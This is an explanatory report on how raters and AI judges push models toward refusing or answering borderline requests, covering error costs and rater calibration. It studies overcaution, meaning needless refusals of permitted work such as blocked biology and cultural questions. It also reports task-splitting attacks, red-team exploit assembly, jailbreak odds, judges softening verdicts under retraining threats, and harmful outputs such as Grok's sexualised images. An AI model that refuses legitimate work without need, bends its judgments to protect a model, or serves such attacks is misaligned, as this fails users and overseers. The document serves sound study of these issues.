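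In the second, the model judged the answers directly. It read a plain-language version of the rules and gave each answer a verdict, and the same ranking applied to these verdicts. The rules produced labels for 465 pairs. The direct judge tied on 22 of these, which left 443 to compare, and it chose the opposite answer from the rules in 93 of those. Lyu and Rahmani then trained Gemma 4 12B on each set of labels using direct preference optimisation, with five random seeds per set.

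| | Judge's labels | Rules' labels | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, of 1,319 harmless prompts | 45.6% | 40.5% | 5.1 points (4.7 to 5.5) |
| Refused, of 655 toxic prompts | 84.8% | 85.0% | −0.2 points (−0.6 to 0.1) |

The model trained on the judge's labels refused more harmless prompts and was no more likely to refuse toxic ones. Yet the judge seems to have leaned away from refusing. It ranked a refusal first in only 11 of the 443 pairs, while the rules did so in 84. If ranking refusals first more often makes a model refuse more, the judge's labels should have produced the more permissive model.

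The judge's verdicts were also inconsistent. In 295 pairs it called one answer helpful compliance and the other a justified refusal, although the first verdict normally implies that the request was acceptable and the second that it was not. The judge assessed each answer separately and often seems to have approved of the answer whether it complied or refused. This combination never occurred under the rules, because the model recorded each prompt's attributes once and both answers shared them. It is unknown whether the judge's inconsistency caused the extra refusals.

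The evidence for the 5-point difference is also weaker than its interval suggests. The interval covers only variation between training seeds, and Lyu and Rahmani designed the comparison after seeing their main results. The rule-based labeller selected the pairs, so no model was trained on pairs selected by the judge. A pattern search of each answer's first 400 characters identified refusals. Answers were limited to 200 tokens (words or parts of words), which cut off 71% of the rule-trained model's replies to harmless prompts and 66% of the judge-trained model's. Fewer refusals may therefore not have meant more useful answers.

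Recording the attributes exposed one-sided errors that a verdict alone would hide. On prompts that six people had also labelled, the model marked 73 as asking for step-by-step instructions, while the human vote marked only 30 of those and no others. The model also marked 36 prompts as having an educational purpose where the human vote did not, and missed one where it did. Under the rules, wrongly marking a prompt as asking for instructions can make a refusal look justified, and wrongly marking it as educational can make a refusal look unjustified, so the two errors may partly cancel out.

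### Wording, scales and the choice of model

Small changes to a judge's instructions can move its average verdict. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a judging prompt with the same definition of harm and used each with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that it labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Changes in surface wording alone moved the share by up to 20.1 points. Some of the strictest versions described the judge as a seasoned content safety specialist rather than a senior AI safety evaluator.

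Requests involving copyright made up a quarter of the total but accounted for roughly four fifths of that movement. Across all six models that Zhang tested, the share judged harmful moved by up to 39.6 points for copyright, by no more than 5.4 points for any other category, and not at all for harassment. Rewording seems to matter most where the definition of harm is open to argument, as it always is for borderline requests. The experiment had no human labels, so it cannot show which wording was right.

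*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ten recent models with human raters. The models' toxicity and sentiment ratings were close to the human ones, with a mean deviation of 0.11 points on a seven-point scale. But changing only the rating scale moved a judge's average toxicity score by up to 0.93 points, and changing only the model moved the average by up to 0.53 points. Judges rated toxicity too high on a scale from −3 to 3, perhaps because they treated zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint.

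In a second task, the judges marked answers to difficult questions as right or wrong. They were about 96.5% accurate on average, and more detailed prompts barely changed that figure but made the errors less one-sided. Wrong answers marked right made up 81.3% of the mistakes with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. Neither task involved refusals, but both show that a developer can change a judge's lean without noticing any change in its accuracy.

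Telling a judge the consequences of its verdict can also shift that verdict. In *Context Over Content* (2026), researchers told three judges that a model would be retrained or decommissioned depending on their verdicts. The judges then called the same poor answers unsafe about 17% less often, in relative terms. Human raters also respond to what happens after a mistake, but in this study nobody faced a penalty.

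### One judge in place of a crowd

The strongest argument for AI judges is that when a policy changes, a developer can update the judge's instructions and relabel the entire dataset, so no labels based on the old policy need to remain. An AI judge also doesn't tire or become distressed, and it usually gives the same judgment when run again. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found almost no change between repeated runs for eight of their 11 judges, and changes of about 3% to 6% for the other three.

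That consistency can increase a lean's effect. Suppose 60% of human raters would choose the refusal for a type of borderline request, and a judge with a similar average view chooses it 95% of the time because it applies the same threshold to every pair. At an optimisation strength of β = 1, the human labels would raise a 20% refusal rate to 27%, as calculated earlier. The judge's labels give a reward gap of ln 19, or 2.94, and would raise it to 83%. Training on the judge's probabilities instead of its single choices would reduce the effect if those probabilities reflected real disagreement.

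The judge may also have acquired its lean from earlier raters. Ko and colleagues found that versions of their model that refused more requests were less likely, as judges, to pick the harmful but more helpful answer (a correlation of −0.93). Most of the versions came from the same base model and similar data, so the pattern may not hold more widely. If it does, cautious raters could produce a cautious chatbot that then labels the training data for the next one, with no new human raters to correct the lean.

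Using several judges helps when their leans differ. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging three models cut the deviation from human ratings by more than a third. Averaging helps less when most models share a lean. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 judges on pairs of answers that were identical except that one included an apology. Nine judges favoured the answer with the apology, one was close to neutral, and one, Command R, disfavoured it by 49 points. Averaging all 11 would still leave a preference of about 46 points for the apology.

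The choice between human raters and AI judges therefore depends heavily on whether the developer checks the judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an AI judge explicitly validated it against people. A developer can use a few hundred human-labelled borderline pairs to find a judge's lean, then reword its instructions before it labels a million more. Without those pairs, a mixed group of human raters is safer, because at least some of their leans cancel out.

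## What does each kind of error cost?

The best models of late 2026 rarely make either error on plainly harmless or plainly harmful requests. Most of their remaining errors are on borderline requests, where reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. How far raters should lean therefore depends on how much harm each error does. These harms are hard to compare because over-refusal usually does a little harm to many people, while under-refusal occasionally does great harm to a few.

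### Error rates in late 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, covers both kinds of error. Anthropic counted how often its models declined to engage with sensitive but harmless prompts, and how often their responses to harmful prompts facilitated the harm. The prompts covered 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic ran each test through the API (the interface for software developers) without a system prompt, and again with the system prompt of its consumer chatbot, which includes safety instructions.

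| Model | Harmless prompts refused: API / chatbot | Harmful prompts where the response helped: API / chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% / 0.34% | 5.33% / 0.47% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% / 0.47% | 3.66% / 1.46% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% / 0.59% | 3.06% / 0.46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% / 1.54% | 3.33% / 0.80% |

The chatbot's system prompt made all four models help with fewer harmful requests and refuse more harmless ones, as a more cautious criterion would.

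These prompts are much easier than borderline ones. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, Jordan found that Opus 5 refused 6.2% of harmless prompts, about 70 times its 0.09% here. The figures for harmful prompts also depend on a strict standard for what counts as a failure. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name a drug dose for injection but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic counts such answers as failures because of their procedural detail, although many discouraged drug use. A public health worker might consider the same answer correct partial compliance.

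The table also leaves out the classifiers that screen requests to Fable about cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic said in its June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that these classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests and would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Fable users therefore have more harmless requests blocked than the first column shows.

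Figures from OpenAI and Google are not comparable with these. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, so this test is harder than Anthropic's. It also measures only under-refusal, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Google's model cards for Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 gave only the change in unjustified refusals since an earlier model, not the absolute rate.

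### Lost users and lost goodwill

A refusal can make a user leave, but simply comparing refused and answered conversations exaggerates the effect, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early anyway. Models choose their words with some randomness, so the same model will sometimes refuse a prompt and sometimes answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared such cases in two public collections of chatbot conversations, adjusting for the content and riskiness of the prompt, and recorded whether the user sent another message after the first reply. For Koala-13B, an early model, the gap between refused and answered conversations fell from 21 percentage points in the raw comparison to 3.

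Kireyev analysed each model separately within each pool of conversations and obtained precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and pool. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect, and one of those involved the only model without safety training. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, compared with 9.8 points for the version released in January 2024. The effect also depended on the users. A refusal by GPT-4o made them 7.6 points less likely to continue in general traffic, but only 2.9 points less likely in a pool chosen for its risky prompts.

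Users continuing a conversation is not always a good sign. With GPT-3.5, refusals seemed to increase continuation by 8.2 points, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Those GPT-3.5 users retried or escalated the refused request in 78% of their non-empty messages after a refusal. Because Kireyev's estimates also include correct refusals, they measure the harm to a chatbot's operator from refusing risky prompts, which may be quite different from the harm to a user from a needless refusal. The models are also old, and many of the people using these research sites were enthusiasts or testers.

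*Let Them Down Easy!* reports a controlled experiment that varied the user's motive and the chatbot's reply independently. Each of 480 participants asked chatbots eight neutrally worded questions, such as a request for classic jokes. Half the questions came with an innocent motive and half with a malicious one, and the reply was a full answer, partial compliance or some form of refusal. Partial compliance lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again less than half as much as a direct refusal did.

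But participants preferred a full answer even when playing someone malicious. They also reacted worse to a refusal in that role than in an innocent one. A developer who set the raters' criterion by user satisfaction would therefore weaken correct refusals along with needless ones. The participants were all in the United States, and the researchers couldn't check how faithfully they played their roles.

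In this experiment, partial compliance meant giving a deliberately vague reply without disclosing that anything had been withheld. Someone with an innocent need might not realise the answer was incomplete, whereas after an open refusal they would at least know to look elsewhere.

Even a correct refusal can do harm through its tone. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and found that 70% of the refusals gave ethical reasons, which place the blame on the request. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 apologised in at most 4%. About 40% of refusals about suicide and self-harm still presented the request as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. The study did not test how users reacted, so this harm is plausible but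 unmeasured.

### Lost work and lost knowledge

A developer may knowingly accept over-refusal, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false positives but thought that misuse could be catastrophic. In Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answered the blocked requests. Through the API, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the same block produced an outright refusal unless the developer had set up a fallback. In August, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85% within two months of launch, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology.

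Overly cautious safeguards can lower a model's benchmark scores on software tasks. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks. Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 blocks more defensive coding than Opus 5, although much less than Fable 5 did. Classifiers caused these losses, not rater preferences, but the losses suggest how a cautious criterion can hinder legitimate technical work.

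Trained models can show the same tradeoff. In tests of cyber-related coding requests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused legitimate ones more often.

McBain and colleagues (2025) found both errors in chatbots' answers to questions about suicide. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, they had 13 clinicians rate the risk of 30 questions, then put each question to three chatbots 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk questions directly and never answered the highest-risk ones, but they did not reliably distinguish the levels in between. Gemini was much less likely to answer, even when the question asked for basic statistics. Such a refusal leaves a researcher or a worried parent without the information, and a person at risk might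 lose more if the chatbot offered nothing else.

Refusals on political and social topics can change without notice. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 issues. Refusal rates were low, from 1.2% to 3.9%, but the text was encyclopedic and the refusals clustered in certain topics. GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion in early September. The second change coincided with a Texas bill on abortion pills, but Dai and colleagues have no evidence that the bill caused it.

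Models also refuse questions about some cultures more often than others. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, gave models survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the questions on sensitive subjects, such as gender equality and religious tolerance, and 12.4% of the harmless ones. Refusal was most common for Palestine, at 35.2%, although the models' answers for Palestine were the closest to the real survey results. When a model refused a sensitive question, the probabilities it had assigned to the possible answers were on average closer to the survey than the answers it did give, so the models were withholding some real knowledge.

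Only 29 of the 864 questions were in the sensitive group, and refusing one of them is not always an error. A developer may reasonably want a model to decline to give its own view on religious tolerance. Refusing to say how an average Palestinian would answer is harder to justify, because that is a factual question. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions hardly more often than others and gave the most accurate answers to them, so the loss is avoidable.

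A user's apparent background can affect whether a model refuses a question, even when it is irrelevant to the question. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara attached invented user biographies to factual questions. Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated non-native speaker of English, compared with 3.6% without a biography. An average over-refusal rate doesn't show this difference, and the users refused more often may have the fewest other places to ask.

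### Documented harms from answering

The harm is easiest to establish when the model's output is itself harmful. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, and Grok often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened a formal investigation in January. In a less serious case, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in November 2025 because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in reply to simple requests, though the ruling was open to appeal. In both cases, a refusal would have prevented the output.

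Causation is much harder to establish in the suicide cases. The parents of a 16-year-old boy filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in California in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help, that he got around its safeguards and that he had been at risk before he used it. The company has separately acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

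The family's amended complaint also alleges that OpenAI had replaced an instruction to refuse such discussions with one to keep the conversation going. If so, raters who followed the new policy would have had no lean relative to it, and the fault would lie in the policy. But a blunt refusal might also have been the wrong response to a boy in distress. The parents' account of what was missing is closer to refusing to discuss methods while making sustained efforts to get him help.

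Another family sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with fictional personalities, after their 14-year-old son died in Florida. A federal judge let most of the claims proceed in May 2025, finding only that they were legally arguable. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with several families, so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

Counting such cases cannot settle the question either. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among so many people at risk, some would die after talking to a chatbot even if it had no effect on them, or if it helped on average. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who received different responses. Individual conversations can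 still show that a model broke its policy, which is reason enough to correct it.

When someone uses a model to plan a crime, the question is often whether its answers made any difference. Police in Las Vegas said in January 2025 that the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. OpenAI said the model had given him publicly available information along with warnings. If he could easily have found the same facts with a search engine, refusing him might have changed little.

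Some attackers also hide their intent. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. They had presented the work as legitimate security testing and split it into small, innocent-looking tasks.

Outside testers have tried the same approach on newer safeguards. Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help exploit known software flaws. In 10 sessions, testers collected pieces of an attack through requests that the policy allows, such as explanations of a type of flaw. They built a working exploit in four of these sessions, each time with a weaker model supplying the crucial steps. Because none of Fable's individual answers broke a rule, raters who judge one answer at a time could reduce this risk only by favoring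 refusals of ordinary educational and defensive requests as well.

### Why averages miss the worst harms

A few extreme cases can account for nearly all of the harm from under-refusal. Suppose a needless refusal does 1 unit of harm and a typical harmful answer does 20, but one harmful answer in 10,000 does 10 million. The average harmful answer then does about 1,020 units of harm, of which 1,000 come from the rare disasters. A reviewer who studies 500 harmful answers has a 95% chance of seeing no disasters, and would then probably conclude that the average harmful answer does about 20 units of harm.

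Passing a test is similarly weak evidence about rare events. If a model makes no errors in 3,000 attempts, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 errors in every million such requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

People who want harmful answers also search for prompts that the model fails to refuse. If jailbreak attempts succeeded or failed independently, someone who made ten attempts on a model that refuses 91.5% of them would get through at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards besides the model, but a failure rate over a fixed list of prompts will still tend to understate what a persistent attacker can achieve.

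User satisfaction is an even worse guide, because the victim of a fraud or a poisoning is usually not the user who rated the conversation, and the user who got the harmful answer may be delighted with it. Over-refusal also has rare, severe cases, such as when a person asks what to do about an overdose and gets only a stock apology. Satisfaction scores would miss most of these too, because someone in an emergency is unlikely to stop and rate the reply.

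### When is refusing worth it?

Let L_o be the loss from refusing a harmless request and L_u the loss from answering a harmful one. If p is the probability that a request is harmful, refusing is the better choice when

p > L_o / (L_o + L_u)

If a harmful answer is 999 times as bad as a needless refusal, the model should refuse when the chance of harm is above 0.1%. The same rule applies to a rater who wants to avoid blame, except that the rater weighs penalties instead of real losses.

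The rule can be applied to the signal detection example, in which raters with a sensitivity of d' = 2 moved from a neutral criterion (c = 0) to a cautious one (c = −0.5). Suppose a model with the same sensitivity receives 10,000 requests, 2% of them harmful. With the cautious criterion, the model refuses 93.3% of the 200 harmful requests instead of 84.1%, which prevents about 18 harmful answers. It also refuses 30.9% of the 9,800 harmless requests instead of 15.9%, which adds about 1,470 false refusals. The shift is justified only if preventing one harmful answer is worth about 80 false refusals.

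That figure is an average over the whole shift. The first harmful answers prevented cost about 49 false refusals each and the last ones about 133, because each further step toward caution catches requests that look more innocent than the ones before. The best criterion for a given ratio of losses is

c = (1/d') × ln [(L_o / L_u) × (harmless requests / harmful requests)]

The table applies this formula to the same 10,000 requests.

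| One harmful answer is as bad as | Refuse if the chance of harm exceeds | Best criterion | Harmful requests answered (of 200) | Harmless requests refused (of 9,800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false refusal | 50% | c = 1.9 | 166 | 16 |
| 10 false refusals | 9.1% | c = 0.8 | 84 | 356 |
| 80 false refusals | 1.2% | c = −0.2 | 21 | 2,206 |
| 1,000 false refusals | 0.1% | c = −1.5 | 1 | 6,804 |

In the last row, the model refuses 69% of harmless requests even with the best criterion for its sensitivity (d'). Higher sensitivity would help far more than any change of criterion. If d' rose from 2 to 4 and the losses stayed the same, the model at its best criterion would answer 0.6 harmful requests and refuse about 1,040 harmless ones.

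The share of harmful requests matters as much as the losses do. If 20% of requests were harmful, the cautious shift would add only 6.5 false refusals for each harmful answer prevented. If 0.1% were harmful, it would add about 1,600. This can mislead raters, because safety datasets contain a far larger share of harmful requests than ordinary traffic does. If raters work on an evenly split dataset and think that one harmful answer is as bad as 80 false refusals, they will refuse 88% of the harmless requests when they apply that rule correctly. With only 2% harmful requests, the same rule would have them refuse 23%. Raters can therefore have sensible values and sound judgement and still lean heavily toward refusing relative to what users need.

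Fable 5.1's chatbot system prompt reduced harmful answers by 4.86 percentage points and increased over-refusal by 0.34 points. If 2% of sensitive requests were harmful, the system prompt would prevent roughly 10 harmful answers and add 33 false refusals per 10,000 sensitive requests. It would then be worthwhile if one harmful answer were worse than three or four false refusals, which is easy to accept. This ratio of false refusals to prevented harmful answers is so low because the test prompts are clear-cut, and it would be higher on borderline requests.

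### How cautious should a policy be?

Some people argue that a model should be very cautious when the harm is irreversible. A biologist whose question Fable blocks can ask a colleague or another model, but nobody can undo an epidemic. In its system card, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. If one answer that gives such help is as bad as thousands of false refusals, blocking most biology questions can be the right decision until safeguards become more precise.

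The main objection is that this reasoning has no natural limit. Nobody can measure the chance that a chemistry question will lead to a massacre, and a large enough imagined loss would justify refusing almost anything. One way to limit it is to count only the harm that a refusal would prevent. If refusing prevents a fraction r of the expected harm, the threshold becomes L_o / (L_o + r × L_u). Suppose a harmful answer is as bad as 1,000 false refusals, but the information is so easy to find that refusing prevents only 1% of the harm. The threshold then rises from 0.1% to 9%. This supports great caution about the difficult steps in making a weapon and much less about textbook facts.

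Developers also state in their written policies that refusing has downsides. Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave, describes the risks of over-caution as just as real as the risks of causing harm. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, treats needless refusal as a failure, and in February 2025 the company announced that it would give more weight to what it called "intellectual freedom". The threshold formula is consistent with both documents in that, as long as L_o is above zero, some chance of harm is too small to justify refusing. But the principle doesn't specify how small, so a developer can sincerely hold it and still block most questions about biology.

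A third view is that the ratio should differ by topic. In its constitution, Anthropic asks its models to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message. It says that some tasks are dangerous enough to decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are fine even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little with it. A refusal threshold of one in a million implies that a harmful answer is about a million times as bad as a false refusal, and a threshold above one half implies that it is less bad.

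Separate thresholds are harder to apply than a single one, because raters have to recognise the topic as well as the danger, and an attacker can disguise one topic as another. These thresholds also put most of the burden on people who do legitimate work in topics where the model is more cautious, such as virologists and security researchers. Developers can ease that burden by finding out more about who is asking. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted version. Vetting lowers the probability that a request is harmful, so the model can answer more requests even if the potential harm is judged just as serious. OpenAI applies the same logic in reverse by setting a stricter refusal boundary for high-risk users.

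These difficulties have to be weighed against the added loss from using one criterion for everything. Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests on each of two topics, with 2% harmful in both and d' = 2 as before. A harmful answer is as bad as 10 false refusals on the first topic and 1,000 on the second. With a separate criterion for each topic, the model refuses 356 harmless requests on the first and answers about one harmful request on the second. With the best single criterion, it refuses about 5,550 harmless requests on the first and answers three harmful requests on the second. It is then too cautious on the first topic and too permissive on the second, and the total loss is 54% higher.

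## Can safety raters be calibrated?

After a developer decides how cautious a model should be, raters still have to apply that decision. Calibrating raters means bringing their criterion into line with a stated reference, usually the written policy. This is feasible when a few raters judge differently from their colleagues and the policy clearly settles the requests they judge. It is much harder when the whole pool leans the same way, or when experts disagree about what a good answer is. Most of the methods come from exam marking and content moderation, and there is little published evidence on how well they work for raters who judge refusals.

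### Why agreement can hide a lean

Developers often check labels by measuring how often raters agree, but raters who share a lean can agree more often than raters with no lean while making more mistakes. Suppose a policy calls for refusing 50 harmful requests out of 100 borderline ones and answering the other 50. Two cautious raters correctly refuse all 50 harmful requests, but each also refuses 20 harmless ones, including 18 that both refuse. They agree on 96 of the 100 requests, and each makes 20 mistakes. Two raters with no lean each wrongly answer five harmful requests and wrongly refuse five harmless ones, and they never make a mistake on the same request. They agree on only 80 requests, but each makes 10 mistakes.

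| | Cautious pair | Pair with no lean |
|---|---|---|
| Requests on which the two agree | 96% | 80% |
| Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Errors per rater | 20 | 10 |
| Needless refusals per rater | 20 | 5 |

Judging raters by how often they agree would rank the cautious pair above the pair with no lean, even though the cautious pair makes twice as many errors. Adding similar raters and taking a majority vote would mainly help the pair with no lean, because those two raters make mistakes on different requests.

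In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) concluded from a study of word meanings that standard agreement measures are neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that agreement-based checks would not remove a shift caused by shared strain.

### Test items with known answers

The most direct way to find a lean is to mix requests with known answers into raters' ordinary work. These must include both requests that should be refused under the policy and requests that should be answered. *SITO* (2026) shows why both are needed, in a test of a commercial filter for fraud, gambling harm and similar content. On 1,410 English cases, the filter caught 88.6% of the harmful ones and flagged 1.3% of the harmless ones. A test with only harmless cases would have made it look almost perfect. The two rates give a sensitivity (d') of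 3.4 and a criterion (c) of 0.5, so the filter leans toward permitting.

For gambling, the filter's errors came entirely from its decision threshold. Its risk scores separated harmful from harmless cases perfectly, but the threshold it applied to them missed 14.4% of the harmful cases and flagged no harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught every harmful case without flagging any harmless ones.

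Human raters don't produce risk scores, but a developer can calculate a rater's criterion, c, from the same two error rates. For a rater with d' = 2 and a roughly neutral criterion, a test with 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests estimates c to within about 0.15. That is precise enough to detect a criterion of −0.5 but not one of −0.1.

The test items have to be borderline, because cautious and permissive raters will both get easy ones right. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) offer one way to write such items in *PluriHarms*. They had a language model turn each of 5,692 prompts into 11 versions, from completely benign to unmistakably harmful. From these they chose 150 prompts, 64% of them from the three middle levels. People's ratings rose with the intended level of harm (a correlation of 0.59), but raters also disagreed more at the middle and upper levels. A developer would therefore be least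 sure of the correct answers to the borderline items, which are the most informative ones.

The source of the test items also affects the measurement. The filter in *SITO* caught 93.6% of harmful cases written by Claude but 68% (19 of 28) of those written by Qwen. A developer who draws every test item from one source may measure a lean that doesn't hold for real users' requests.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

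Often there is no answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates anyway. They had medical records in mind, but the method works for any set of labels in which several raters judge the same items. Applied to refusals, it repeats two steps:

1. Start with a guess at the correct label for every request, such as the majority vote. Compare each rater's labels with these guesses to estimate how often that rater refuses harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones.
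2. Use those rates to weigh each rater's votes and recalculate the probability that each request is harmful. Take the results as the new guesses and return to step 1, until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose a cautious rater refuses 95% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones. Their refusal multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. A refusal from a permissive rater who refuses 70% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones is much stronger evidence, because it multiplies the odds by 14. If the cautious rater refuses a request and the permissive one answers it, their decisions together multiply the odds by 0.75. A request that started with an even chance of being harmful now has a 43% chance, whereas a simple vote would be tied.

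The method depends on the assumption, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) states, that raters err independently once the true label is fixed. Under that assumption, the method can detect even a lean that all raters share. Suppose ten raters each refuse 95% of harmful requests and a random 60% of harmless ones. Harmful requests would get nine or ten refusals and harmless ones about six. The method could tell the two groups apart, although a majority vote would refuse most of the harmless requests.

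But raters tend to make mistakes on the same requests. If all ten refuse the same 60% of harmless requests, perhaps because those requests mention poison or weapons, the method will classify them as harmful and estimate that the raters made almost no mistakes.

### Separating strict raters from harder requests

Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, point out another limitation. Dawid and Skene's model treats all requests with the same true label as equally difficult, so Han and colleagues add terms for how items differ. Exam boards face a similar problem, because a marker who gives low grades may be strict or may have received weak essays. Many of them use the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989. In this model, the log-odds that a rater gives a text rating k rather than k − 1 on some question are

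θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here θ is how dangerous the text is, δ is how much danger it takes for raters in general to give a high rating on that question, α is the individual rater's threshold, and τ_k is the added threshold for step k of the scale. If a colleague flags a text 50% of the time, a rater whose threshold is one unit lower will flag it 73% of the time. The usual name for α is severity, which can mislead because, on a scale where high ratings mean more harm, a "severe" rater flags less.

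The model can separate the danger of texts from the thresholds of raters only if the raters judge some of the same texts. If one team judges only requests about drugs and another judges only requests about politics, a difference in their refusal rates could come from the teams or the topics. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) recommends three to five ratings per item and enough shared items to link all the raters.

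Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings of news summaries by 15 people, from data released by OpenAI. In the raw averages, T5, an older model, ranked first among the AI systems, and a model trained to imitate news summaries ranked second. After the ratings were adjusted for differences between raters, two models trained on human feedback ranked highest, ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. Unusually harsh raters had scored one of those two models. They call this a proof of concept, and they had no independent measure of quality to confirm the new ranking.

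A Rasch model cannot detect a lean that the whole pool shares. If every rater's threshold were 0.5 lower and every text were 0.5 less dangerous, θ − α would be the same and so would the ratings. Analysts usually resolve this ambiguity by setting the average rater's threshold to zero, which makes the texts look more dangerous if the raters all have low thresholds. To find the lean, a developer has to fix the danger of some texts in advance, for instance with test items scored by the people who wrote the policy.

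In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used this kind of anchoring to compare AI judges with people. They took 70 social media comments that each had more than 200 human ratings for hate speech, fixed their scores at the human values, and estimated thresholds for nine models. All nine had lower thresholds than the median human, so they flagged comments more readily. Across a larger group of 33 models, more capable ones tended to have higher thresholds (a correlation of 0.52). By contrast, *Judging the Judges*, a Rasch study of marking in English, found that a language model's overall severity matched a human expert's. A judge well calibrated for essays may therefore still need checking on harmful content.

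A single threshold per rater can also be too simple. Sachdeva and Boudol found that all nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall thresholds predicted. Reversing the order of the questions cut the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose a higher rating by almost half. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that common versions of the many-facet Rasch model hold a rater's severity constant across subjects and ignore the order of the work. Human raters' thresholds can drift as harmful examples become rarer, so a developer would need to repeat the measurement.

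### Example cases and narrower questions

Developers who find a lean usually have raters discuss example cases. In the protocol for *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a test of chatbot advice, two raters independently score the same ten responses before the main work begins. They discuss any scores that differ by two or more points on a scale from 0 to 3, and look for one-sided habits, such as always scoring one quality too low. This can bring the raters' scores closer together, but if both raters are too cautious, their scores will match and they will have nothing to discuss. Comparing their scores with the policy author's would expose the shared error.

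Examples can also anchor an AI judge. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which tests how models respond to delusional or distressed users, gives its judge three real conversations that trained people have already scored. But extreme examples do little to define the middle of the scale. *PluriHarms* showed participants a question about the weather as an example of 0 and one about child trafficking as an example of 100. Participants rated everything in between according to their own values, as instructed.

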